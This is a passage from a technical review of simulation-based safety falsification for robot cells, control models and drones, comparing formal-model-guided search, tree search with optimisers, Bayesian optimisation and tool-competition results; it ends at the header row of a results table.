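The gearbox station has only 366 feasible sequences, and the formal model selects 83 of them. Random sampling with 500 runs would try about 273 different sequences, most of them only once or twice. The two-layer method gives each of its 83 sequences six runs, which makes it more likely to find the parameters that cause a collision.

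The comparison leaves out the two-phase search, which would be a stronger competitor at the gearbox station. It could run all 366 sequences once and still have 134 runs for refining the most promising ones. The comparison also leaves out the engineer's modelling time. The two-layer method needs automata for the worker, the robot and the safety rule, while random sampling and tree search need only the one for the worker.

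### False alarms and missed alarms

The formal model makes two kinds of error. In a false alarm, it classifies a sequence as unsafe, but simulating it produces no unsafe run. In a missed alarm, it classifies a sequence as safe, but another search finds an unsafe run of that sequence in the simulator.

| Cell | Sequences selected | Confirmed | False alarms | Missed alarms | False alarms as a share of selected sequences | Missed alarms as a share of known hazardous sequences |
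|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override button | 22 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 4% |
| Gearbox | 83 | 44 | 39 | 11 | 47% | 20% |
| Gearbox with light curtain | 83 | 13 | 70 | 0 | 84% | 0% |

The first two rows follow the paper. The table in Huck's thesis differs by one sequence in each row and gives 21 confirmed sequences in the first and 45 in the second.

These rates are estimates, because nobody knows the full set of hazardous sequences. A false alarm may be a real hazard that appears only with parameters the search did not try. The table includes a missed alarm only if random sampling or tree search found the hazard, so the true number of missed alarms may be higher.

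False alarms use up simulation runs. At the gearbox station, 39 sequences with six runs each used 234 runs, nearly half of the budget. With the light curtain, the 70 false alarms used 420 runs. Most false alarms at the original station arose because the model divided the workspace into a few large areas and treated the worker and the robot as colliding whenever they were in the same area. The light curtain added more because the model does not represent time, so it cannot show that the robot stops before the worker reaches it.

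Missed alarms are more serious because the two-layer method never simulates those sequences. In one case at the gearbox station, the worker leaned over the workpiece and accidentally pressed the start button with an elbow. The robot began to move and could hit the worker's head. The automaton included all of the worker's actions, but it modelled reaching for a part as having no effect on the robot. In the simulator, the elbow and the button were solid objects, so the same action started the robot.

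Huck and colleagues suggest making the safety rule even stricter, so that the model misses fewer hazards but raises more false alarms. This helps if the model is wrong about distance or timing, but it would probably not have helped with the elbow. The robot was idle in the model, and a rule strict enough to cover an idle robot would select almost every sequence. The engineer would have to add a transition that lets the robot start whenever the worker reaches across the button, which requires thinking of the accident first.

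Ordinary modelling errors can have the same effect. Huck's modelling guide warns that if an engineer forgets a transition or fails to update a variable, the model may exclude dangerous behaviour without any sign of an error. The method is also less suitable for robots with neural networks or compiled third-party software, because the engineer may not know enough about how these components behave to write the automaton.

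### Keeping some runs for the other sequences

Huck and colleagues propose using some of the simulation runs for a search that does not depend on the formal model, such as tree search. The engineer would then have to choose another split, between sequences that are dangerous according to the model and all the rest.

In the gearbox case, the model rejects 283 of the 366 sequences, and at least 11 of those are hazardous. If the search used 100 of its 500 runs to try 100 different rejected sequences, it would try about four of the 11 on average, and the chance of trying at least one would be about 99%. The chance of finding a hazard is lower, because a single run may not expose it. The selected sequences would still get four or five runs each instead of six, which seems a small loss for a check on the model. The engineer would need to see only one collision caused by the elbow to learn what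 the model lacks.

Random draws would be much less useful in the first cell, where only one missed alarm is known among more than 4,000 rejected sequences, so a hundred runs would have about a 2% chance of including it. A guided search might do better. Huck suggests a tree search that starts with the selected sequences already in its tree, so that it begins with the likely hazards but can also try variations that the model rejected. The paper also suggests learning the automata from simulation runs, so that unexpected collisions would correct the model. The paper and the thesis give no test results for either proposal.

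### Restricting the search without modelling the robot

Huck's thesis also describes an intermediate method that needs only the worker's automaton, which runs alongside the simulator. Before each step, tree search chooses among the actions the automaton currently allows, and both the simulator and the automaton then carry out the chosen action. Walking speed and other parameters are set randomly. The method treats the robot as a black box, so it also works with compiled software.

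The three-cell experiment used this version of tree search. It found more hazardous sequences than random sampling in the first cell and at the gearbox station with the light curtain, but fewer at the station without the curtain. The difference seems to depend on how common hazards are. At least 15% of the feasible sequences are hazardous without the curtain, compared with about 4% with it. When hazards are common, random sampling keeps finding new ones, while tree search often retries a known hazardous sequence with different parameters, which adds nothing to the count.

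Huck tested this explanation by varying the response time of the light curtain. When the curtain never stopped the robot, tree search did worse than random sampling. As the response became faster and collisions rarer, tree search caught up with random sampling and then increasingly outperformed it. The test covers only one workstation, but because nothing else changed, it is better evidence than a comparison between different cells. An engineer with a poorly protected cell could therefore start with random sampling, fix the flaws it exposes, and switch to a guided search once collisions become rare.

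An automaton that excludes impossible actions still allows a lot of pointless behaviour, such as a worker walking back and forth between the table and the panel. Cronrath, Huck and colleagues (2022) warn in *Relevant Safety Falsification by Automata Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that a learning search may settle on behaviour that is risky but irrelevant. They add a reward for relevant behaviour and adjust its weight by Lagrangian relaxation, a standard technique that turns a requirement into a weighted term in the score.

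Suppose one behaviour has a risk score of 1.9 and a relevance of 0.2, and another has 1.8 and 0.9. If relevance has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.92 and 1.89, so the search ranks the first higher. With a weight of 0.5, the totals are 2.00 and 2.25, and the second ranks higher. A fixed weight would be hard to choose in advance. Lagrangian relaxation typically raises the weight while relevance is below the required level and lowers it when relevance is above that level.

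In an example with an industrial robot, Cronrath and colleagues found behaviour that was as hazardous as what random sampling and Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, had found, but more relevant. In *Automatic Testing and Falsification with Dynamically Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) take a similar approach to self-driving cars. Other road users act as the opponents, and the search constrains their behaviour. In both settings, the engineer still has to decide what counts as relevant, and too narrow a definition could exclude the unusual mistakes that the search is supposed to find.

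## Local optimisers under a tree search: tests on control models

A robot-cell search needs two levels because no optimiser can move gradually from one action to another. Control software doesn't have this problem. The input to a simulated car gearbox, for example, consists of throttle and brake positions over time, which are all continuous numbers, so one optimiser could adjust them all at once. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018) still put a tree search above the optimiser, because an optimiser on its own tends to settle near its first good result and miss failures elsewhere. They tested the upper level by running the same optimisers with and without the tree, which the robot-cell studies did not do.

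### Turning a requirement into a score

Engineers in this field usually write the safety requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about values that change over time, such as "the speed always stays below 120". Fixed rules then turn the requirement into a score called robustness. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe it as a measure of how much a run satisfies or violates the requirement. A negative value means a violation, so the search looks for the lowest value it can find. The main rules are:

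- A comparison gives the margin to the limit, so a speed of 110 against a limit of 120 gives 10.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over time, and "eventually" takes the highest.

Suppose the requirement is that, at every moment, either the worker is more than 0.5 m from the robot or the robot is slower than 0.25 m/s. A short run with three moments might look like this:

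| Distance (m) | Robot speed (m/s) | Distance margin | Speed margin | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.75 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The run's robustness is the lowest value in the last column, 0.15, so the run meets the requirement. If the robot had moved at 0.4 m/s at the third moment, both margins would have been negative and the robustness would have been −0.15, so the run would have violated the requirement.

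The result depends on the units. With speed in millimetres per second, the speed margin in the third moment would be 150, so the robustness would be 0.2, the margin in the second moment. If the optimiser then made the robot faster in the third moment, the robustness would not change until the speed came within 0.2 mm/s of the limit. Dividing each margin by its limit reduces this problem, but the engineer has to know to do it.

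Robustness and the hand-made risk score both depend only on the worst moment of a run. An engineer can convert the risk score into robustness by subtracting it from the threshold. With a threshold of 1.7, for example, a run that scores 1.5 has a robustness of 0.2. The optimisers described below would therefore work with either.

The scores differ in how much they guide the search before a failure. If the requirement only limits contact force to, say, 140 newtons, every run without contact has a robustness of 140, whether the robot missed the worker by a centimetre or by three metres. The risk score avoids this flat area because it includes a distance term. An automatic score needs no separate design work and cannot contradict the requirement, but it contains only what the engineer wrote into the requirement.

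### How the tree and the optimiser share the work

Zhang and colleagues divide each gearbox run into five segments of equal length and hold the throttle and brake constant within each, which gives ten parameters. They also divide the throttle range into three bands and the brake range into five, which gives 15 combinations, or regions, for each segment. The tree search picks a region for each segment in turn, and the optimiser picks exact values inside those regions.

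Each node that the tree search adds fixes the regions for the first few segments. The optimiser then runs for 5 to 15 seconds and varies all ten parameters, keeping the values for those segments within their regions and letting the values for later segments lie anywhere in the permitted range. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the node's value. In the robot cells, the tree search instead completed each sequence at random, so a new node's first value came from a single run.

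A node higher up the tree takes the lowest value among its branches instead of their average, so one promising result keeps a branch attractive however many poor results follow. This avoids the problem with averages described for the six robot cells, where a reliable near miss could outrank a rare collision. Using the lowest value works because the models are deterministic. If scores varied by chance, one lucky result could keep the search on a poor branch.

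The tree search stops after 20 to 40 nodes, whereas the complete tree for the gearbox has 813,616. If the search has not found a violation by then, the optimiser runs for up to 300 more seconds in the most promising sequence of regions. This last stage resembles the refinement phase of the two-phase search, but uses all its time on one candidate.

Zhang and colleagues set the limits in seconds and report no run counts. With the largest settings, the tree search could use 40 × 15 = 600 seconds and the last stage 300, which matches the 900 seconds given to the optimisers without a tree. Some versions with a tree had less time, only 400 seconds in one case, so extra time cannot explain their better results. Tuning may partly explain them, because the researchers chose settings for each optimiser that did well across these same test problems.

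### Results with and without the tree

The tests covered eight requirements on three models: the gearbox, a fuel controller for a car engine, and a free-floating robot with four thrusters. Zhang and colleagues used random search and three optimisers: a variant of Nelder–Mead, which the two-phase search used; CMA-ES, which works with a group of points at once; and simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse point to avoid getting stuck. The table shows how many of ten trials found a violation with the basic version of the tree search.

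| Requirement that the search tries to violate | Random search | CMA-ES alone | CMA-ES with tree | Nelder–Mead alone | Nelder–Mead with tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed is at least 20 in third gear | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Speed does not stay between 53 and 57 from 10 s onwards | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Car does not reach 100 and then slow to 65 by the end | 0 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
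| Engine does not drop from 4,770 to 600 rpm within a second | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Fuel mixture stays within 5% of its target | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fuel mixture is never more than 1% off for four seconds | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Robot does not arrive at its destination | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total out of 80 | 41 | 56 | 73 | 30 | 66 |

The tree helped Nelder–Mead most. Alone, Nelder–Mead did worse overall than random search, but with the tree its successes more than doubled. Simulated annealing improved similarly, from 25 successes to 65. Zhang and colleagues explain that their Nelder–Mead variant explores very little, so it quickly gets stuck on a harmless input. The ten or twelve parameters in these tests may also have been too many for it, since McKinnon cites failures with as few as eight.

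The 30 successes for Nelder–Mead alone are weaker evidence than 30 independent successes would be. The program used for these tests starts Nelder–Mead from fixed points rather than random ones, so all ten trials on a requirement give the same result, and every entry is either 0 or 10. In effect, Nelder–Mead had one attempt at each of the eight requirements and violated three.

CMA-ES explores more by itself and gained less from the tree search. Its clearest gain, from 3 to 9 of ten trials, was on the requirement about the drop in engine speed. The gain from 4 to 7 on the requirement about reaching 100 and then slowing down could easily be chance with so few trials.

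In several tests, adding the tree search increased the running time without improving the results. CMA-ES always found an input that kept the speed between 53 and 57, but the average time rose from 194 seconds without the tree to 697 with it. For the robot, the time rose from 120 seconds to 338. The results were worst for the requirement that the mixture must not stay more than 1% off target for four seconds. Random search violated it in all ten trials, and every optimiser did worse, with or without the tree. This is plausibly because many scattered inputs violate the requirement, but the robustness score steers the optimisers away from most of them.

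The robot test involves no person or obstacle, so it is less relevant to hazards than its name suggests. The robot has to travel to a point four units away in each direction within five seconds and arrive slowly. The requirement is that it never does so, so a "violation" is a successful trip. The test does show that the method can control four thrusters at once, a problem with 12 parameters.

Zhang and colleagues also varied their settings on the requirement about reaching 100 and then slowing down. With the exploration bonus almost switched off, simulated annealing succeeded in one trial out of ten and Nelder–Mead in none, compared with eight and four at the normal setting. The number of segments had a larger effect. With three segments instead of five, no optimiser found a violation in any trial. With ten, the successes of CMA-ES fell from seven to five and those of simulated annealing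 from eight to three, because the optimisers had to search a larger space in the same time. An engineer who divides a worker's behaviour into steps faces the same choice, and needs steps fine enough to include the hazard but few enough to search within the simulation budget.

### CMA-ES: a cloud of samples

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) works in rounds called generations. In each generation, it draws random points from a bell-shaped cloud, scores each with one run, and ranks them. It then moves the centre of the cloud towards the better points and stretches the cloud in the directions where they lay. If faster walking and a placement further to the left tend to raise the risk together, the cloud becomes long and narrow along that diagonal, and the method draws the next points along it.

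Like Nelder–Mead, CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores. It also searches a wider area before narrowing, so a single misleading point has less influence.

The disadvantage of CMA-ES is that it needs many runs. A common rule sets the generation size at 4 + 3 ln n, rounded down, where n is the number of parameters. This gives seven runs for three parameters and ten for ten parameters. The published robot cell had a cap of eight runs per sequence. With three parameters, CMA-ES would complete one generation and have one run left, so it would amount to random sampling around a starting point. It becomes useful when each sequence can have at least several dozen runs, and preferably hundreds.

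### Bayesian optimisation: a cheap model of the score

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all its earlier runs, whereas Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES soon discard most of theirs. The model predicts the score for any untried parameters and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, which is small near earlier runs and large far from them. A formula called the acquisition function uses both numbers to choose the next run. Evaluating the model takes a fraction of a second, so the program can compare thousands of candidates before it simulates one.

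The choice of acquisition function is one of the main topics of *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization* (Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues, 2022). The next table compares three acquisition functions on two invented candidates. In this example, the search has done 20 runs, and the lowest robustness so far is 0.32.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted robustness | 0.30 | 0.45 |
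| Uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Prediction minus 0.68 × uncertainty | 0.27 | **0.18** |
| Chance of a value below 0.32 | **66%** | 37% |
| Chance of a value below 0 | almost 0% | **13%** |

The third row is the lower confidence bound, an optimistic estimate of how low the robustness could be. The factor of 0.68 comes from a formula that Ramezani and colleagues use, and the factor grows slowly with the number of runs. This rule picks B. The fourth row is the ordinary probability of improvement, which picks A because A is very likely to be slightly better than the best run so far. But a slight improvement is of little use in a safety test if the run is still harmless. Ramezani and colleagues therefore change the target to a negative value, so that the rule favours candidates that might violate the requirement. With this change, the rule picks B. The same reasoning applies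 to the robot cell.

Standard Bayesian optimisation has several weaknesses. Ramezani and colleagues put the limit for one common version at about ten parameters. With many parameters, the search spends too many runs at the edges of the permitted range. The time needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting it to 1,500 runs takes about 3,400 times as long as fitting it to 100. Large flat areas and jumps in the score also make it hard to fit one model to the whole range.

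Ramezani and colleagues address these problems with TuRBO, which fits its model only inside a box around the best point so far, called a trust region. The box doubles in width after several improvements in a row and halves after repeated failures. When it becomes too small, the search starts again with a new box. They argue that this also deals with flat areas and jumps. The argument is convincing for a jump outside the box, which no longer distorts the model, but less so when the best point lies on a flat area, because the box then shrinks around a point that gives the search no information, much as Nelder–Mead does, until the restart.

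They also let the engineer tell the search where violations are likely. The method tries those areas first but can abandon them if the scores show that the hint was wrong. Extreme parameter values are an obvious choice, since earlier studies found that they violate many benchmark requirements. Huck's two-layer search on the workstations used the same idea without a statistical model, starting with the highest and lowest permitted values.

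### Which optimiser suits which search

The next table gives rough ranges for one search over continuous parameters. They combine the limits above with the way each method works.

| Method | Number of runs | Number of parameters | If the same input can give different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelder–Mead | About ten to a hundred | Up to about seven | Weak, because one lucky score can misdirect it |
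| Standard Bayesian optimisation | About 20 to a few hundred | Up to about ten | Good, because the model can allow for random error |
| Bayesian optimisation with a trust region | About a hundred to a few thousand | Ten to a hundred or more | Good if the box contains enough runs |
| CMA-ES | Several hundred or more | Several dozen | Fair, because each move combines several points |

The last column is the least certain. Zhang and colleagues tested only deterministic models, so their results don't cover noise. Robots with simulated sensor errors would need a separate comparison.

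For the published robot cell, with three parameters, Bayesian optimisation looks like the most natural alternative to Nelder–Mead. Eight runs per sequence are still very few, because a model of three parameters needs several points before its predictions are useful. Bayesian optimisation would help more if one model covered several similar sequences, so that a dangerous walking speed found in one could guide the search in the next. This would require a measure of similarity between sequences, such as the error distance from the two-phase search.

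### Comparisons on shared benchmarks

An earlier comparison described by Ramezani and colleagues tested CMA-ES, Nelder–Mead, simulated annealing and SNOBFIT on the same benchmark problems. SNOBFIT, which also builds a model of the score, did best, although it could not find violations of every requirement. The researchers noticed that it often tried extreme parameter values when the score gave it no direction. This led to a simpler method called line-search falsification, which optimises along random lines through the parameter space and also tries extreme values. It did better than SNOBFIT without building a model. Part of SNOBFIT's success may therefore have come from trying extreme values when its model was no help.

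Ramezani and colleagues then compared Bayesian optimisation with such earlier methods. They found that local models significantly improved results on the requirements that were hardest to violate. Hints from the engineer helped most when few simulation runs were available, as is usual in a robot cell. The choice of acquisition function made a noticeable difference only on some problems.

Results outside safety testing support the same conclusion. *Scalable Global Optimization via Local Bayesian Optimization* (2019) compared TuRBO with CMA-ES, Nelder–Mead, random search and several other methods on problems with 12 to 200 parameters, including one in which a robot pushes objects. TuRBO did best on most of them. However, these tests scored methods by the best value they found, whereas a hazard search only needs to find a value that crosses a threshold.

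The broadest recent comparison is ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) presents the falsification results of eight tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, with up to 1,500 runs per trial. The benchmarks include a gearbox, a fuel controller, a line of five cars, an aircraft that must not hit the ground, and a pacemaker.

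The following table shows some results for random search and two of the tools, ForeSee and CRLFal, with the average number of runs needed in successful trials in brackets. ForeSee is a successor to the method by Zhang and colleagues. It runs CMA-ES under a tree search, but its tree branches over the parts of the requirement instead of the segments of the input, which avoids comparing margins in different units. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning and rewards each step by how much it contributes to a violation.

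| Requirement | Random search | ForeSee | CRLFal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (473) | 10 of 10 (31) |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 10 of 10 (19) | 7 of 10 (52) | 10 of 10 (21) |
| If the engine stays below 3,000 rpm, the car stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 of 10 (472) | 10 of 10 (252) | 10 of 10 (53) |
| Last two cars are at least 15 apart at some point in every 30 s | 10 of 10 (12) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 (4) |
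| Last two cars regularly stay at least 8 apart for 5 s | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 (523) | 8 of 10 (44) |
| All neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart | 6 of 10 (397) | 10 of 10 (102) | 10 of 10 (40) |

Across all 16 requirements on the gearbox and the cars, random search succeeded in 136 of 160 trials, ForeSee in 143 and CRLFal in 158. Guidance mattered a lot on the few requirements that random search could hardly violate and very little on the rest. On the second and fourth requirements in the table, ForeSee did worse than random search, which violated both in about a dozen runs. It is therefore worth spending the first few dozen runs on random samples before using a more elaborate method.

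CRLFal has the best record on these two models, with a budget of only 100 runs per trial. In the mobile-robot study, reinforcement learning found few additional types of collision in 20,000 runs, but the task was very different. The goal there was to find as many types of collision as possible, while CRLFal had to find one violation by setting a few continuous inputs, with a reward for each step.

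Bayesian optimisation gave mixed results. One version, ConBO-LS, violated the gearbox requirements in 90 of 100 trials, as many as random search. But its 1,500 runs had to cover all ten requirements, which put it at a disadvantage in this comparison. Another tool, Part-X, divides the search space into smaller areas and fits a local model to each. It succeeded in all 100 trials, with a limit of 2,000 runs, and needed about 31 runs on average to push the car's speed past 120. These results fit the finding by Ramezani and colleagues that local models work better, but the unequal run limits prevent a firm conclusion.

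A new entrant, GLLMPro, uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs and gives it the scores of earlier runs. It pushed the car past 120 in the first run of every trial. The prompt makes this easier by naming the inputs "throttle" and "brake", since anyone who knows what a throttle does would try full throttle first. In a robot cell, common sense about workers could similarly help the model propose dangerous mistakes to simulate. However, the benchmarks are public, so GPT-5 may also have been trained on them.

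Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner. Participants ran the tests on their own computers, chose many of their own settings, and sometimes skipped benchmarks. The organisers checked whether the submitted inputs caused violations, but participants reported their own run counts. Some tools also used knowledge that an engineer would not normally have. ATheNA combines robustness with a hand-made score for each requirement, which its developers designed by examining the models' internals. Even so, it never got the car above 120, so a hand-made score does not guarantee success.

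### What carries over to robot cells

A two-level search also suits a robot cell, but for a different reason. In a control model, neighbouring regions touch and an optimiser can cross from one to the next by itself, so the tree only spreads the search more widely. In a robot cell, the search cannot work without the upper level. The lower level would also have to change. Zhang and colleagues use the tree to choose an early segment and the optimiser to choose all later ones. A worker's later actions are discrete, so the program would have to complete the sequence at random or from a list of feasible sequences, and optimise only the parameters.

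Slow simulation is another obstacle. Huck's experiments on the workstations took about 30 minutes for 500 runs, or 3.6 seconds per run. At that rate, 15 seconds at a node would allow about four runs, just enough for the first simplex with three parameters, and the full 900 seconds would allow 250. ForeSee gives CMA-ES ten generations at each node. With three parameters and the usual generation size, that would take about 70 runs, so a budget of 500 runs would cover only seven nodes. A robot search under such limits has to examine many candidates briefly, as the two-phase search does, or use a much faster simulator.

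Contact makes the score harder for an optimiser to follow. The nearest equivalent in these tests is the requirement that the speed is at least 20 in third gear. Zhang and colleagues treat the gear as a yes-or-no condition, so the score gives no guidance until the car is in third gear, just as a force limit gives none until the robot touches someone. CMA-ES alone succeeded in six of ten trials and simulated annealing alone in none. With the tree, they succeeded in ten and nine. But random search also succeeded in all ten, so the requirement was not hard to violate. None of the models in either study includes contact forces or a person, and whether a tree helps as much when the score is flat and the dangerous area is small remains untested.

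The tools also stop at the first violation of each requirement, whereas the two-phase search continues and counts hazardous sequences. ConBO-LS comes closest to the goal of the robot search, because after finding a violation of one requirement it uses its remaining runs on the others. A robot version could treat each action sequence as a separate requirement, but 500 runs across 266 sequences would average fewer than two per sequence.

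## Drone tests that start from an ordinary flight

Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella (2023), in *Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, start with a flight that went well and change the surroundings until the flight becomes unsafe. The tools for control models, by contrast, may try any input in the permitted range, even one unlike normal use. The system under test is PX4, an open-source autopilot, with a module that detects obstacles by camera and steers around them. The search controls box-shaped obstacles near the route. A flight counts as unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle.

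### Rebuilding a recorded flight

PX4 logs the drone's position, its sensor readings and the commands it receives. Replaying the commands in a simulator does not reproduce the flight, because wind affects the real drone and because the real drone differs from its model in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy. Khatiri and colleagues therefore let the simulated drone fly the same mission by itself, and they search for an obstacle that makes it take the recorded path.

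They compare two paths by dynamic time warping, which pairs the points of one path with those of the other, in order, so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. This total is low for two drones that take the same path at different speeds.

The real flight crossed an empty car park with a 12-metre cargo container in the middle. The search started with a 3-metre cube on one side of the route or the other, and adjusted its position, size and rotation. On average, it reduced the largest gap between the simulated and real paths from 6.9 m to 1.1 m for one starting position and from 2.3 m to 1.1 m for the other. The search could hardly have done better, because simulated flights with identical settings differed from each other by an average dynamic time warping distance of 58.5, and the final replicas differed from the real flight by 63 and 59.

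Only the path matches. In one repeat, the final obstacle was a 3 × 3 × 5.8 m box, which looks nothing like the container, and other repeats produced different boxes. An engineer who knows the site would do better to enter the real obstacle.

### Moving a second obstacle into the way

The next stage adds an obstacle to make the flight harder. Khatiri and colleagues tested this stage on a different flight, which they created in the simulator, so no real flight went through both stages in their experiments. The drone flies to a point about 50 m away and back, going around a building on its direct route. A second building of the same size stands 15 m to the right, where it does not affect the flight. The drone stays at least 3.4 m from both buildings.

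The method can move, resize and rotate an obstacle. In this test it only moved the second building, to keep the scene realistic, which leaves two parameters. The search tries to minimise

S + 2 × D.

D is the drone's closest distance to any obstacle, and S is the smallest combined distance to all obstacles at any one point of the path. S helps guide the search early on because it falls as the second building gets closer, even before the drone reacts to it.

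The search changes one coordinate at a time:

1. It moves the building 4 m in each direction and simulates both positions.
2. If one of them improves the score, it keeps the better one and continues from there. After a series of moves in the same direction, it doubles the step.
3. If neither improves the score, it halves the step.
4. After repeated failures, or when the coordinate has used its share of the budget, it turns to the other coordinate. It repeats the whole cycle as long as it keeps finding improvements.

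The program stores every result and never simulates a position twice. After it moves the building 4 m to the left, it already has the result for the previous position, so the next step takes only one new evaluation.

Each search was limited to 50 evaluations of ten simulations each, all ten using the same layout, so a full search could use 500 runs. Khatiri and colleagues ran the search ten times, and every time it found a layout in which the drone hit an obstacle, after an average of 37 evaluations. In these final layouts, 25% of the simulations ended in a crash and 84% were unsafe, which apparently includes the crashes.

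In the paper's example, the search moved the second building almost 8 m to the left and about 1 m forward. With the buildings even closer together, the drone always flew around the left side and stayed safe. The danger arose at intermediate gaps, where the drone chose different routes in identical simulations. An engineer who tested only a wide gap and a very narrow one would have missed this danger.

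### A safe start or a random one

The drone search starts its refinement from the ordinary flight. The two-phase search for robot cells also begins with an expected run, but it uses that run only to choose a sequence and then starts its refinement from random parameters.

This saves a run and makes the result easier to understand, because the engineer can compare the harmless flight with the crash and see that moving one building by 8 m made the difference. Staying near an ordinary flight also favours plausible hazards, much as the error distance does for a worker's mistakes.

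However, the search depends heavily on where it starts. It accepts only improvements, so it can't get past an area where the flight becomes safer before it becomes dangerous. All ten repeats began with the second building in the same place. Their success shows that the search works despite random variation in the simulator, but it is little evidence that the search would work from other starting positions, which Khatiri and colleagues agree need testing. A random start doesn't tie the search to one area, but the search may then use most of its few runs in harmless areas.

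Neither team compared the two kinds of start. In a robot cell, an engineer could use both. If a nominal run was a near miss, the hazard is probably close to it in the search space, so the refinement should start there. If the nominal score was low, a random start makes more sense.

### The drone competitions

Software-testing researchers have compared such searches in a yearly competition since 2024. It began at the workshop on Search-Based and Fuzz Testing (SBFT), and the International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST) joined in 2025. Each tool receives a mission without obstacles and has to place boxes in a marked area so that PX4 flies too close to them or crashes. The boxes must leave a possible route.

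In the first edition, each tool could simulate up to 200 tests per mission, according to Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues (2024), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2024*. The organisers then drew up to 20 of its reported tests at random, simulated each one five times and gave every run points for severity:

- 5 points if the drone came closer than 0.25 m
- 2 points from 0.25 m up to 1 m
- 1 point from 1 m up to 1.5 m
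- 0 points at 1.5 m or more.

The score of a test is

10 × average points / (number of obstacles² × flight time in minutes).

Suppose the five runs earn 5, 2, 2, 1 and 0 points, an average of 2. With two obstacles and a four-minute flight, the test scores 1.25. With four obstacles instead of two, it scores only 0.31, so the formula strongly favours simple scenes.

| Tool | How it chooses obstacles | Total for six missions |
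|---|---|---|
| WOGAN-UAV | A neural network learns to generate layouts like those that caused failures | 53.7 |
| TUMB | Monte Carlo tree search, with a new obstacle at each level | 52.0 |
| CAMBA | Changes earlier layouts of two obstacles, guided by flight logs | 41.1 |
| DeepHyperion-UAV | Looks for failures with different features | 21.3 |
| AmbieGen | An evolutionary algorithm prefers layouts that force a long detour | 18.5 |
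| Surrealist (baseline) | The local search by Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella | 9.7 |
| TAIiST | A language model proposes scenarios | 5.8 |

The top two tools scored more than five times as much as the baseline, which produced valid failures in only three of the six missions. Every other tool produced them in at least five.

The scoring exaggerates this gap because it rewards long lists. Each reported test beyond the first 20 received half the average score without being simulated. TUMB reported 707 tests, while the baseline reported 43, which is not surprising because it improves one layout at a time. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, since WOGAN-UAV scored 23.3 and TUMB only 10.0 on the three missions that later editions reused.

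The 2025 edition let each tool select 20 of its own tests and gave no credit for the rest. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) reports that two tools and a baseline ran on three missions at the SBFT event. Entrants at ICST included an evolutionary algorithm (Lechthaler, Prandi and colleagues, *Evolv-1 at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025) and a form of Q-learning with a bonus for little-tested choices (*TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, 2025).

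The overall winner at both venues, described in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025), combined random sampling with a good deal of prior knowledge. PX4's planner favours headings close to the direction of the goal, so the tool puts a long box across the route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other, to make the drone go around the shorter side. A second box, close to the first and at right angles to it, blocks the way back to the route and forces the drone into a tight S-shaped path. The tool chooses the length, angle and position of the first box at random.

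It then tests each layout in a simplified simulator, which runs the real planner but replaces the physics of flight with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s. The simplified simulator is about ten times faster than the full one. It runs a full simulation only for layouts with a small predicted distance. A robot-cell search could likewise screen layouts with a simple model of how the worker and robot move.

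### A neural network that predicts the distance

Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, replace the simplified simulator with a neural network. The network takes the size, position and rotation of two obstacles and predicts how close the drone will come to them. They trained and checked it with 2,716 simulations of one straight flight. For other missions, the program rotates and shifts the scene until one leg of the route lies on that straight line. The program can then screen many random layouts before simulating any of them.

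Of 900 simulated layouts on three missions, 375 (42%) were unsafe, compared with about 10% from the random generator that supplied the training data. However, the 900 runs don't include the 2,716 used to train the network. If the random generator also found 10% on the new missions, the network would need about 830 runs on those missions to make up for its training runs. The method therefore suits a team that tests the same autopilot on many routes, but would be a poor choice for a single robot cell with 500 runs.

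The predictions were also less accurate on new missions. The typical error was 0.5 m on the training mission, 0.7 m on a mission that crosses the obstacle area once, and about 1.4 m, almost as large as the safety distance, on two missions that cross it more than once. The network receives information about only one leg of the route, so its predictions cannot account for obstacles that the drone meets again on another leg.

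The third and latest edition, in 2026, had four missions, according to *UAV Testing Competition 2026* (2026). The two venues ranked their participants separately, as ICST had announced in its call. Shrinah and colleagues recalculated results for three missions, with a limit of 100 simulations each, and added their own method, which had not competed. Their table is therefore not an official ranking, though removing their method does not change the order of the others.

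| Method | Scored tests confirmed as unsafe | Severity score on the three missions | Variety of flight paths on the three missions | Combined rank (lower is better) |
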